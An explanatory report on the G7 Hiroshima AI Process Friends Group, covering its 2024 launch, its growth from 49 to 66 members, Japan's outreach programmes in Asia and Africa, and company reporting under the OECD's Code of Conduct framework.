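# The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and the spread of the process beyond the G7

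## What the Friends Group is and how it was launched

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group is a voluntary group of governments that support the principles and the code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 agreed in 2023. Japan launched it in Paris on 2 May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, and by March 2026 it had 66. The group is not based on a treaty and has no power over its members.

The G7 is a forum where the leaders and ministers of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) coordinate policy. The European Union also takes part. The G7 has no permanent staff, and the seven countries take turns chairing it for a year. For analysis it often turns to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich countries. Japan called for international guidelines on AI research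 and development at a G7 meeting in Takamatsu in 2016, and the OECD then took up the subject and published its AI Principles in 2019. This history comes from *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024), a summary by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which now runs the Friends Group.

### The rules of 2023

The Hiroshima AI Process began in May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT. G7 leaders meeting in Hiroshima told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and gave them until the end of the year. The leaders suggested governance, copyright, transparency and foreign disinformation as topics, and named the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international public-private body, as partners.

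OECD staff wrote a report on risks and opportunities from material that the members supplied, and G7 digital ministers held an interim meeting online on 7 September. On 30 October, in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders welcomed a set of 11 Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct with 11 matching actions, both for developers of advanced AI. On 1 December the digital ministers added a wider set of Guiding Principles for everyone who builds or uses AI. They combined these documents with the OECD report and some joint projects in the "Comprehensive Policy Framework", which the leaders endorsed five days later in the G7's *Joint Statement* (2023).

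The Guiding Principles are mostly single sentences. The wider set, which the G7 (2023) attached to the ministers' December statement, repeats the 11 for developers and adds a twelfth, on improving digital literacy and sharing information about new risks. The detail is in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, and three of its actions give the flavour:

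- Under the first action, developers should test their systems before release and at several later points, with outside testers as well as their own. The methods include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Developers should watch for systems that make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to build, that help attackers find and exploit software flaws, or that copy themselves or train other models.
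- Under the third, developers should publish a report with every significant new release, covering the results of those tests and the uses for which the system is unsuitable.
- Under the seventh, developers should mark AI-generated content "where technically feasible", for instance with watermarks. The mark should identify the model or service but need not identify the user.

The Code of Conduct uses phrases such as "as appropriate" throughout. The G7 presented the actions in the Code as a stopgap for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". A government that does not build advanced AI itself can only encourage or require others to carry out red-team exercises or publish model reports, which makes it harder to say what a country does when it "supports" the Code.

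### Why seven countries and the EU wanted company

Most companies that develop advanced AI have their headquarters in a G7 country, so the G7 could reach the Code of Conduct's main audience on its own. It had much less influence over other governments that were starting to write their own AI rules. Hiroki Habuka and David Socol de la Osa, two legal scholars in Japan, make a commercial case for a common reference text in *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a May 2024 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They argue that it lowers costs for developers, who must pay to comply several times over if national rules diverge. Their argument is mainly about rules within the G7, but it becomes stronger as more regulators work from the same text.

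The G7's standing was also in question, because seven countries that produced about 26 per cent of world GDP in 2023, by the same report's figures, had written rules for a technology with effects everywhere. In their October statement, the leaders had already told ministers to consult governments outside the G7, including those of developing countries. In December the ministers put a promise to "expand outreach to partner governments" at the head of their work plan for the next year, and the Friends Group grew out of that promise. They returned to it in March 2024, with Italy now in the chair, in an annex available in Japanese as the G7's *広島 AI プロセスの成果の前進* ("Advancing the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process"). The outreach described there was modest and consisted of awareness events, exchanges of views and online material.

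The outreach was slightly at odds with how the G7 had described its achievement. The December statement presented the framework as proof that "democracies can act quickly to lead the way", yet the first 49 supporters included the United Arab Emirates and Laos, which is a one-party state. Countries were asked to support the "spirit" of the process rather than its text, which made room for these two to join.

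### Twenty minutes in Paris

Japan chaired the OECD's annual ministerial meeting on 2 and 3 May 2024, for the first time in ten years and on the 60th anniversary of its membership. During the meeting, it held a side event titled "Towards Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI: Promoting Inclusive AI Governance". The event began at 10:55 on 2 May and lasted about 20 minutes, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2024).

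Prime Minister Kishida Fumio announced in a speech, after a video about the Hiroshima AI Process, that the Friends Group was starting that day with 49 countries and regions (Kishida, 2024, *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, published by the Japanese government). He argued that AI affects "humanity at large", so it matters that "many countries share a common understanding" of its development and use. The rest of the speech dealt with technical projects: a GPAI centre in Tokyo, and support for tools that verify who created a piece of content, as a defence against disinformation.

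Four short responses followed. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, praised Japan's work and promised that the OECD would continue to contribute. Alejandro Encinas Nájera of Mexico and Grace Fu of Singapore spoke for the new group's members, and both said their governments would take an active part. Both held trade portfolios, which is to be expected at an OECD ministerial but suggests that their governments had not sent AI regulators. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, joined online. He called the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct important and hoped that the group would make progress with participation from the Global South. His remarks did not commit OpenAI to anything, although it is the kind of developer that the Code of Conduct addresses.

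At a press conference later that day, a reporter asked how Japan meant to use the group. Kishida largely repeated the speech, saying that Japan would work with the other members to implement the two texts (Kishida, 2024, *Press Conference by Prime Minister Kishida Regarding His Visit to France*). He gave no timetable or next step.

The side event was separate from the OECD's formal business on AI at the same meeting. Matsumoto, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, chaired the AI half of an agenda item called "Solution-Oriented Approaches to Emerging Challenges", where ministers discussed a revision of the OECD AI Principles. The meeting adopted the revised principles and a ministerial statement at its closing ceremony. The revision was related to the Hiroshima AI Process, because the OECD had aligned its review with the results of the process on generative AI. But the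 Friends Group itself began with an announcement by one prime minister, not with a formal adoption by the OECD.

Press reports were also imprecise about the event. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2024) reported that Kishida had unveiled an international framework for regulating generative AI, and GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the “dark side” of AI* reported that 49 countries "signed on to the agreement". The framework was five months old by then, and the new element on 2 May was the list of supporters. Neither Kishida's speech nor the foreign ministry's account of the event mentions any signing.

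### What a government takes on by joining

Joining the Friends Group commits a country to very little, and all of it is voluntary. Kishida defined the group as a "voluntary framework" for countries that support "the spirit" of the process, and the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) used nearly the same words two years later in its Action Plan. The strongest language at the launch was Kishida's statement that Japan and the other members "will work to implement" the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct. The Code of Conduct lists actions for developers, so a government can act on that statement only indirectly, by promoting the text to its companies or by building it into guidance or law. Japan had already written the Guiding Principles into its voluntary AI Guidelines for Business.

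The group holds meetings for "information sharing and view exchanges" and works with industry and academia, according to *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況* (2025), a set of slides on digital governance by its chair, Iida Yoichi. Iida comes from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, whose Office of AI Policy handles inquiries about the group, and there is no sign of a separate secretariat. The ministry's official membership page, *Supporters* (2025), consists of a one-sentence definition and lists of members. No charter or other founding text, budget, admission procedure or duty to report can be found in what the Japanese government has published about the group.

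Members met in person for the first time in February 2025, almost ten months after the launch. Attendance also appears to be optional, since 34 of the 66 members came to the second in-person meeting in March 2026, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). That meeting produced a plan of activities for the coming year, which are again voluntary. According to the ministry's *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025), participants in the Partners' Community, the companies and international bodies that have supported the group since February 2025, take on no duties, financial or otherwise. Japan has made no such written statement about member governments, though nothing in the record points to a heavier burden on them. Even the Reporting Framework, the OECD questionnaire on how the Code of Conduct works in practice, is for organisations to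 fill in, not states.

In explaining Australia's membership, the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the framework as a voluntary set of principles consistent with Australian policy and with other global principles the country already supported. The department mentions no new measures. It says the group would help Indo-Pacific voices be heard on AI, which is a diplomatic benefit.

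The Friends Group includes the G7 members themselves, although it is commonly described as a club of countries outside the G7. The 49 founding members on the foreign ministry's list for 2 May 2024 are the seven G7 countries, the European Union and 41 others. Later totals also include the G7 countries and the EU. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) counts 57 countries and one region, the EU. Measuring the spread beyond the G7 therefore requires subtracting eight from the headline number.

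### Early assessments

David Boling, an analyst at the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Japan wanted to influence how other countries regulate AI, but that its approach would be to "nudge countries, not judge countries". He thought the effort rather incremental and doubted that it could produce more than "statements of high-level principles with limited value". The record of the launch supports his view of governments' commitments. His criticism is less fair to the Code of Conduct, whose passages on weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying models are much more specific than high-level principles.

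Habuka and Socol de la Osa were more positive, calling the G7's endorsement of the two texts, with the backing of the Friends Group, a "significant milestone". They argued that even a voluntary code can shape what counts as good corporate practice, that private contracts can refer to it, and that a court may look to it when deciding whether a developer was negligent. Governments drafting new AI laws can also borrow from it, and the two scholars thought the Friends Group made this more likely. Microsoft paid for their report, which is relevant to its argument for a voluntary code because Microsoft itself develops advanced AI. The scholars also made a criticism similar to Boling's, that the Code of Conduct "lacks specificity to serve as useful material guidance".

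There was some evidence that a non-binding G7 text could influence law. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* reports that members of the European Parliament who worked on the EU's AI Act told the think tank that the Code of Conduct had directly inspired some sections. This is the drafters' own recollection, and the Code can only have influenced later changes, because the European Commission proposed the act in 2021, two years before the Code existed. The EU also took part in the G7 process, so its example is little evidence of whether a government that had no hand in the text would use it.

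Habuka and Socol de la Osa wanted the G7 to revise the Code of Conduct to include agreed definitions, a standard format for developers' public reports, a common way to share incident information, and perhaps certification of high-risk systems. These changes would give regulators in countries such as Chile or Thailand more guidance and information, but they might also have made the group harder to assemble. The Government of Japan explained at the time that the drafters had kept the wording somewhat abstract so that parties with different perspectives could agree on it. Forty-one governments outside the G7 had just done so.

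## Which countries joined and how Japan recruited them

Most of the 41 governments that joined the G7 and the EU at the launch already worked closely with them. The 49 founding members were the EU itself, 36 of the 38 OECD countries, five EU states outside the OECD (Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania), and only seven countries from outside both organisations (Argentina, India, Laos, Serbia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates). This could be expected of a group launched at the OECD's annual meeting, but it makes the founding list weak evidence that the Hiroshima AI Process appealed to countries beyond these existing partners, and the countries that joined later are better evidence.

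### From 49 members to 66

Kenya joined first, on 14 May 2024, twelve days after the launch, according to the *News & Updates* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The page lists Brunei and Nigeria as joining on 30 May, Israel on 9 June, Cambodia on 6 September and Viet Nam on 2 December, which brought the total to 55 members. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt joined between the first Tokyo meeting in February 2025 and 29 October 2025, when the ministry published a list of 58 members.

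Of these nine countries, only Israel belongs to the OECD, and none belongs to the EU. Five are in South-East Asia and three are in Africa, which had no founding member. Four joined within six weeks of the launch. Governments rarely respond that fast to a new request, so Japan had probably approached them before the event in Paris.

Growth then slowed. Only five countries joined between July 2024 and October 2025, but another eight joined in less than five months after that. The ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) gives the new total of 66 without naming the newcomers. Peru and Switzerland appear to be two of them, because neither was on the October list but the ministry counts both among the Friends Group countries that came to Tokyo in March 2026, and it mentions only one observer, Brazil.

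The Philippines is probably a third. It was also missing in October, and its officials attended the March meeting as part of a study visit. The foreign ministry's account of that visit, *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026), marks only Brazil as an observer. Kazakhstan is less certain. An undated Government of Kazakhstan report, *Japan's Minister of Communications Welcomes Kazakhstan's Participation in the Hiroshima AI Process*, written after December 2025, mentions the country's participation in the group's activities but not when it joined, so Kazakhstan may be one of the eight or a later addition.

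The type of country is easier to establish than the names. By October 2025 the group included every EU state and every OECD country except Switzerland. Once Switzerland was in, the other seven newcomers could only come from outside both organisations, provided that no member had left in the meantime. The membership therefore developed as follows:

| Date | Total | OECD countries | EU states outside the OECD | Other countries | The EU itself |
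|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | 36 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| February 2025 | 55 | 37 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| October 2025 | 58 | 37 | 5 | 15 | 1 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 | 5 | 22 | 1 |

Countries outside the OECD and EU rose from a seventh of the group to a third. Excluding the G7 countries and the EU, membership grew from 41 to 58. The group has become more diverse, though the number of members is better evidence of goodwill than of commitment. No OECD or EU countries are left to add, so any further growth has to come from elsewhere.

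Five of the 19 countries in the G20 were missing from the October 2025 list: Brazil, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Pakistan and Bangladesh, which each have more than 150 million people, were also missing. Some of these may be among the unidentified countries that joined in early 2026, but nothing suggests that China or Russia has joined. China's absence matters most for the Code of Conduct, because China has many developers of advanced AI. Presumably China did not want to join, Japan did not want to invite it, or both. Brazil came closest to joining, as the sole observer in March 2026.

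### What Japan offers

Japan's documents show what it offers other governments more clearly than why any of them joined. At the close of the first Tokyo meeting, Ikuina Akiko, a junior foreign minister, said that Japan would help developing countries improve their conditions for AI and set up governance, according to the foreign ministry's report *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs IKUINA Akiko attended the closing ceremony* (2025). Programmes for India, Africa, South-East Asia and Central Asia followed between August and December. The ministry's overview page, *AI Diplomacy*, presents them alongside the Friends Group and includes a commercial purpose, "promoting the global expansion of Japan's AI business".

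Central Asia provides the strongest case for seeing these programmes as recruitment. Japan launched an AI partnership with Kazakhstan, the Kyrgyz Republic, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan in Tokyo on 20 December 2025, at the six countries' first leaders' summit. None of the five Central Asian countries was on the October membership list. *Central Asia-Japan Partnership for AI Cooperation*, a one-page outline by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, divides the work into joint projects, governance and training. Under governance, Japan offers help with AI strategies, roadmaps and legislation, and the next item is to "strengthen cooperation through the Hiroshima AI Process".

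In the *Tokyo Declaration of the Summit of the "Central Asia plus Japan" Dialogue* (2025), the leaders welcomed the partnership and agreed to work together on governance for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. This is the usual language of the Hiroshima AI Process, but the declaration does not name the process. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) does not name it either in its account of the follow-up visit in February, when AI officials from all five countries spent a week at Japanese ministries, laboratories and the country's AI Safety Institute. The account describes a networking event with start-ups and briefings on Japanese AI policy, where the process may well have come up.

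Kazakhstan's ambassador, Yerlan Baudarbek-Kozhatayev, discussed both the regional partnership and the Friends Group with Hayashi Yoshimasa, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, at a single meeting. The Government of Kazakhstan, which reported the meeting, does not say that one led to the other, and the priorities it attributes to Hayashi are staff training and language models in national languages. The order of events is consistent with recruitment, but a causal link is an inference. There is no comparable evidence for the other four countries.

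Japan also had reasons for the partnership that had little to do with AI rules. A few days before the summit, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Eyes AI Cooperation with Central Asia* that Japan aimed to strengthen economic security by using AI in mineral development and supply chains. A Central Asian government could want that cooperation and regard joining the Friends Group as a small courtesy to Japan, the summit's host.

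The timing of Japan's AI initiative in South-East Asia is evidence against the theory that such initiatives served to recruit countries to the Friends Group. Japan proposed the initiative to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has 11 members, on 26 October 2025. The foreign ministry's outline, *ASEAN-Japan Co-Creation Initiative for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, names the Friends Group as a channel of cooperation. It has the same three pillars as the later Central Asian plan, plus a fourth, infrastructure, with support for AI models in local languages. At least six ASEAN countries already belonged to the group when Japan made the proposal, and Malaysia and Indonesia were on the list published three days after it. Only Myanmar, the Philippines and Timor-Leste remained outside the group.

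Earlier ASEAN programmes had not offered much on AI either. The ASEAN-Japan digital work plan for 2025 was the first to mention AI explicitly, according to Fulcrum, a Singapore-based analysis site, and Brunei, Cambodia and Viet Nam had already joined the Friends Group in 2024. Japan's offers here therefore look more like a way to give existing members something useful to do than a way to recruit them. Japan continued these efforts at a meeting in Hanoi on 15 January 2026, where Hayashi proposed a joint statement on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The digital ministers adopted it, as his ministry reports in *ICT国際戦略の推進* ("Promoting international ICT strategy"). He also presented a work plan for the year, which Japan had drafted partly to help its own companies sell overseas.

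The Philippines might be an exception because it apparently joined after the October initiative, though no document connects the two. Japan and the Philippines signed a declaration of intent on AI cooperation on 28 May 2026, according to a list of press releases by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026), but Philippine officials had already attended the Friends Group meeting by then.

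There is even less evidence that Japan's cooperation programs recruited India or the African members. India was a founding member, and the two governments launched their AI cooperation initiative 15 months later, during Prime Minister Modi's visit in August 2025. Japan announced its plans for AI training and governance in Africa the same month, at the TICAD 9 development conference, when Kenya and Nigeria had been members for more than a year. Egypt joined between March and October 2025, so the conference may have played a part in its decision, but Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not claim that it did.

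Study visits are the most direct recruitment method on record. From 14 to 20 March 2026 the foreign ministry hosted AI officials from Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam. The programme opened with the Friends Group meeting, and most of the remaining days went to Japanese companies and research institutes, including four start-up pitch sessions and a visit to a drone manufacturer. Brazil, which was not a member, attended the meeting at Japan's invitation but did not join the group.

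### A criticism of the Central Asian programme

Timur Dadabaev, a professor of international relations at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, is more critical of the Central Asian partnership. East Asia Forum published his article in January 2026, and The Caspian Post reprinted it as *How Japan Leads Central Asian AI Talks by Focusing on Governance*. He worries about what comes with the training Japan provides, but he credits Japan for concentrating on training and institutions, while China tends to bundle digital platforms with finance and South Korea works through its companies.

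Dadabaev expects AI to enter Central Asian government through routine work such as customs checks, for example in tools that predict which shipments are risky. He argues that global technology firms and research institutes usually choose the data for such tools, sort it into categories and decide what counts as a good result. A customs service can therefore end up using a foreign definition of risk or efficiency in its daily work, while the technology appears neutral. The knowledge gained from the data may also stay abroad. He concludes that the programme could raise local capacity but could also entrench outside administrative models, especially in states that lack their own analysts to question the systems.

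The article appeared about a month after the launch, so it is a warning about how the partnership could develop, not a record of harm. It concerns AI tools inside public administration and does not discuss the Friends Group or the Code of Conduct. Its argument still applies to one part of Japan's offer, the help with national AI strategies and legislation, because a government with few specialists may adopt whatever model its adviser brings. But the Code of Conduct leaves so much to national discretion that it would be a poor way to impose a model.

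The Japanese government does not appear to have answered Dadabaev. In its outline, it had already promised AI governance "tailored to each country's needs", which recognises the problem in general terms but leaves open who decides what those needs are. Dadabaev points to a response from the region. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has proposed a regional AI partnership centre in Astana, which would put some of the expertise in Central Asia. In an interview with ANKASAM, a Turkish think tank, Dadabaev spoke more warmly of Japan's approach to the region, arguing that steady work on education and administrative reform builds trust and often produces more durable partnerships than visible power politics. The two positions are compatible, because countries are most likely to keep using the models of an adviser they trust.

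### Attendance at the two Tokyo meetings

Membership grew by a fifth between the two in-person meetings, but fewer governments attended the second. About 40 of the 55 member countries and regions sent senior officials, at the level of a ministry's director-general, to Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. On 15 and 16 March 2026, 34 of the 66 members took part. These figures include Japan. The attendance rate fell from roughly 73 per cent to 52 per cent.

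Some countries sent higher-ranking delegates to the second gathering, however. *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae had announced it as a ministerial meeting in a video message to the AI summit in India. Nine countries were represented at ministerial level: Japan, Cambodia, Finland, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Peru and Switzerland. This count includes Norway, although its speaker was a state secretary, a political deputy to a minister. The other 25 of the 34 delegations were of lower rank, and Japan was the only G7 country represented at ministerial level.

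The newer members were more prominent. Ministers from two of them, Malaysia's Gobind Singh Deo and Cambodia's Chea Vandeth, gave the two ministerial keynote speeches. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications reports in *Minister Chea Vandeth Leads the Ministry Delegation to the 2nd Meeting* (2026) that Chea Vandeth spoke about Cambodia's experience of adopting and governing AI and had come at Hayashi's invitation. Six of the member countries present also had officials on the Japanese foreign ministry's study visit. Some of the turnout therefore reflects Japan's effort as host as much as the members' own interest.

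It is hard to tell which large members attended. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes the 40 or so participants in 2025 as including the G7, as does NICT, a Japanese public research institute, in *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025). That would mean the United States, by then under President Trump, sent someone. The ministry's 2026 report does not describe the participants this way. According to official accounts, officials from the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam attended the second meeting, in addition to the nine countries with ministerial representation, and a Singaporean regulator moderated one of the discussions. The other 21 delegations are unnamed, so American and Indian attendance in 2026 is unconfirmed. India's attendance in 2025 is also unconfirmed.

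Lower turnout in Tokyo may not mean that members have lost interest. The second meeting came only a month after the large AI summit in Delhi, and some governments may not have wanted to send people to Asia twice for similar discussions. The group also meets online regularly and in person about once a year, according to the chapter *ICT国際戦略の推進* in the 2026 white paper of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Attendance at the online sessions would be a better measure of routine engagement, but the white paper gives no figures for it. The available signs of active participation are concentrated in a few countries. Apart from Japan, only Egypt, Singapore and Thailand lead projects as governments in the Action Plan from the March meeting.

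## Use of the Code of Conduct outside the G7

Few organisations outside the G7 have publicly reported on how they apply the Code of Conduct. By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports by 44 organisations under the Reporting Framework. Seven of the 44 are from outside the G7 countries, three of them from EU states. The Friends Group has 58 members besides the G7 countries and the EU. Only six of these have a reporting organisation: Denmark, India, Israel, Luxembourg, Romania and South Korea. None of the six is in Africa, South-East Asia or Latin America.

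The Code of Conduct is addressed to developers, so company reports are the most direct public evidence of its use. They are an imperfect measure, because a company can follow the Code without reporting, and a report does not prove that the company follows it.

### Who may report

A government's membership of the Friends Group does not make its country's companies eligible to report. Under the OECD's rules for the first version of the framework, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or to GPAI, or that has adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, the formal text behind its AI Principles. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Washington-based Brookings Institution and Center for Democracy & Technology, discusses these rules in a footnote and names 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations cannot report: Brunei,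 Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam. Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus might qualify through the EU's adherence. The list predates the group's growth to 66 members, so the number of excluded countries may now be higher.

This rule explains much of the gap in South-East Asia and Africa. It excluded seven of the eight South-East Asian members at the time, all except Singapore, and two of the three African members, Kenya and Nigeria. A Thai or Kenyan company that wanted to show how it applies the Code of Conduct could not use the process's own channel. In Latin America, by contrast, companies in Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico could have reported because their countries belong to the OECD, but they did not. Companies in Singapore, Australia and Norway also could have reported and did not.

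Bogen and colleagues recommend admitting organisations from every Friends Group country. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* still bases eligibility on an organisation's home country, and its launch announcements for the new version don't mention opening it to Friends Group members. No organisation from any of the 13 countries had published a report by the end of November.

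### What the reports contain

The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on topics ranging from risk assessment and security to the labelling of AI-generated content and spending on safety research. Organisations answered in free text, at any length. The first 24 reports ranged from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60, according to the annex by Bogen and colleagues. The report from Anthropic, which develops some of the most advanced models, was 10 pages.

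Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", and companies often answered that they had a policy without explaining how it worked. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test results, and most did not separate existing measures from planned ones. TELUS Digital, a Canadian firm, marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Bogen and colleagues also found that some large model developers had the staff to answer in detail but mostly pointed to documents they had already published.

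The OECD checks that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but not whether its answers are true. Organisations attest to their own accuracy, and the OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code of Conduct. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving false information or for acting against its own report. The rules do not specify who would investigate, so removal would probably depend on a journalist, a rival or a former employee finding the discrepancy.

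The OECD also requires a new report at least every 12 months, but it does not seem to enforce this strictly. Nine of the first 25 organisations, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not published a second report by the end of November 2026, although more than a year had passed since their first. OpenAI's two reports appeared almost 18 months apart. The switch to a new questionnaire in 2026 may explain some of the delay.

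The reports are still useful as a record of what companies were willing to say publicly. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?*. According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, most organisations told users when AI was involved, but watermarks and similar tools, which the Code's seventh action calls for, were largely at the trial stage in bigger firms. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Several participants found that writing the report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive staff, which is a benefit even if nobody checks the report.

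### The Partners' Community

Japan set up the Partners' Community in February 2025. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications intended it to help Friends Group governments understand and implement the process, and to encourage AI developers in each country to use the Reporting Framework. The ministry saw wider reporting as a way to make the Code of Conduct effective.

The 16 founding participants were 12 companies, the OECD, the World Bank, Japan's aid agency JICA and SaferAI, a European non-profit. The companies are all Japanese or American, and all of them reported in the first round, 11 by the end of April 2025. They filed almost half of the round's 25 reports, but it is doubtful how many of those the community prompted. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NEC, NTT and OpenAI had already sat on the task force that advised on the questionnaire.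 These companies were probably inclined to report anyway. All 17 members of the task force came from G7 countries.

The community had grown to 38 participants by March 2026, and they still had no obligations. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group that is itself a participant, names 32 of them on its web page *Hiroshima AI Process*. Infosys, an Indian IT services company, is the only company among these 32 from outside the G7. It published its first report in December 2025. Two months later it hosted a session on the framework in Delhi with the OECD, Microsoft and the Japanese ministry, as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* records. Infosys is a single example of what the community was meant to achieve in Friends Group countries.

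### Version 2.0 and the second round of reports

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, at an industry event alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. It presented the new version again on 2 June at a side event of its annual ministerial meeting. Japan had presented the Friends Group at a similar side event two years earlier. The June event also covered the OECD's AI Policy Toolkit for governments, and a panel discussed how common reporting practices could support national policy.

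The new questionnaire replaces open-ended questions with structured ones. It has different questions for organisations that develop models, build applications on them or only deploy AI, and it covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Organisations can also refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of writing new descriptions of them. The OECD (2026) tested the changes with organisations from seven countries.

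Smaller firms were the main target. Eighteen of the first 24 reporters had at least 250 employees, and Bogen and colleagues found that small firms often lacked the staff to report, or could not answer questions about training data because their suppliers held the information. The OECD wanted to reach beyond large model developers to the many businesses that build on or use their models. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, argued that this would help firms of all sizes adopt AI, which was also a priority of France's G7 presidency. In their declaration (G7, 2026), the ministers commended the revised framework and welcomed the Friends Group's growth among developing countries. The drawback of focusing on smaller firms is that a small company that uses someone else's model can report little on the Code's most demanding actions, such as testing whether a model helps people to build weapons.

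The OECD asked organisations that wanted to be included in its next analysis to submit their reports by 1 September 2026. It published 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November.

| Home of the organisation | First round, 2025 | Second round, to 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Italy and the United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
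| Other EU states | 2 | 2 |
| India, Israel and South Korea | 3 | 3 |
| **All reports** | **25** | **35** |
| **From outside the G7 countries** | **5 (20%)** | **5 (14%)** |

The second round had ten more reports than the first. Ten reports came from France, which had none in the first round and held the G7 presidency in 2026. Organisations outside the G7 submitted the same number of reports in each round, so their share fell. They account for 10 of the 60 reports across both rounds, or 17 per cent. No organisation from Italy or the United Kingdom, both G7 members, has submitted a report.

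The reports from outside the G7 also come mostly from organisations that the Code of Conduct was not primarily written for. The South Korean reports are from Fayston Preparatory School and By My Side Labs. Samsung and Naver have not reported. MGOIT, the Romanian organisation that reported, has fewer than ten employees. The clearest exception is AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, but it has not reported since March 2025.

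More reports may follow, because the OECD accepts them at any time. At the launch it named 55 organisations that had pledged to report under version 2.0, and 20 of them had done so by the end of November. Mistral AI, the French model developer, had pledged but not reported.

### What member governments planned

The Action Plan from the March 2026 meeting in Tokyo includes comparing the Code of Conduct with other frameworks and holding training on AI governance. Its annex has 20 entries. Two come from the governments of Singapore and Thailand, and the other 18 come from companies, non-profits, international bodies and other partners.

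Singapore's entry is the most relevant to the Code of Conduct. Its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, offered to work with Japan to map the Code against the expanded ASEAN guide on AI governance. Officials would match the provisions of the two texts and note where one is more demanding than the other. A company that already follows the ASEAN guide could then see which of the Code's actions it still has to take. This would make the Code easier to use in South-East Asia without replacing the region's own guide. Singapore also proposed a workshop with Japan on the performance and safety of chatbots, and a session on the risks of AI agents.

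After a workshop in August 2025, Thailand planned a second with the OECD, Japan and the United Kingdom. Participants would test a prototype of the AI Policy Toolkit and gather South-East Asian views, to align the toolkit with the Hiroshima AI Process and the OECD AI Principles. The World Bank and the Japanese ministry offered AI Academy courses in Japan for Friends Group members, on topics such as staff skills, infrastructure and AI in local languages. The courses cover building and using AI, and the plan lists them separately from its governance work. Egypt's communications ministry is listed as a co-leader of governance seminars, but the annex doesn't describe its role.

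Much of the rest is work that partners were already doing. Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group documents list Autodesk's transparency cards for its products, Salesforce's free training courses and an AI security website run by KDDI. The United Nations Development Programme included a plan to mobilise $10 billion, which hardly depends on the Friends Group. Some partners proposed new work. Fayston Preparatory School planned a paper comparing the Reporting Framework with the way schools are run, and CAIDP offered a webinar and an information page on the process. All of these were plans as of March 2026, so they show what members and partners were willing to offer, not what they had completed.

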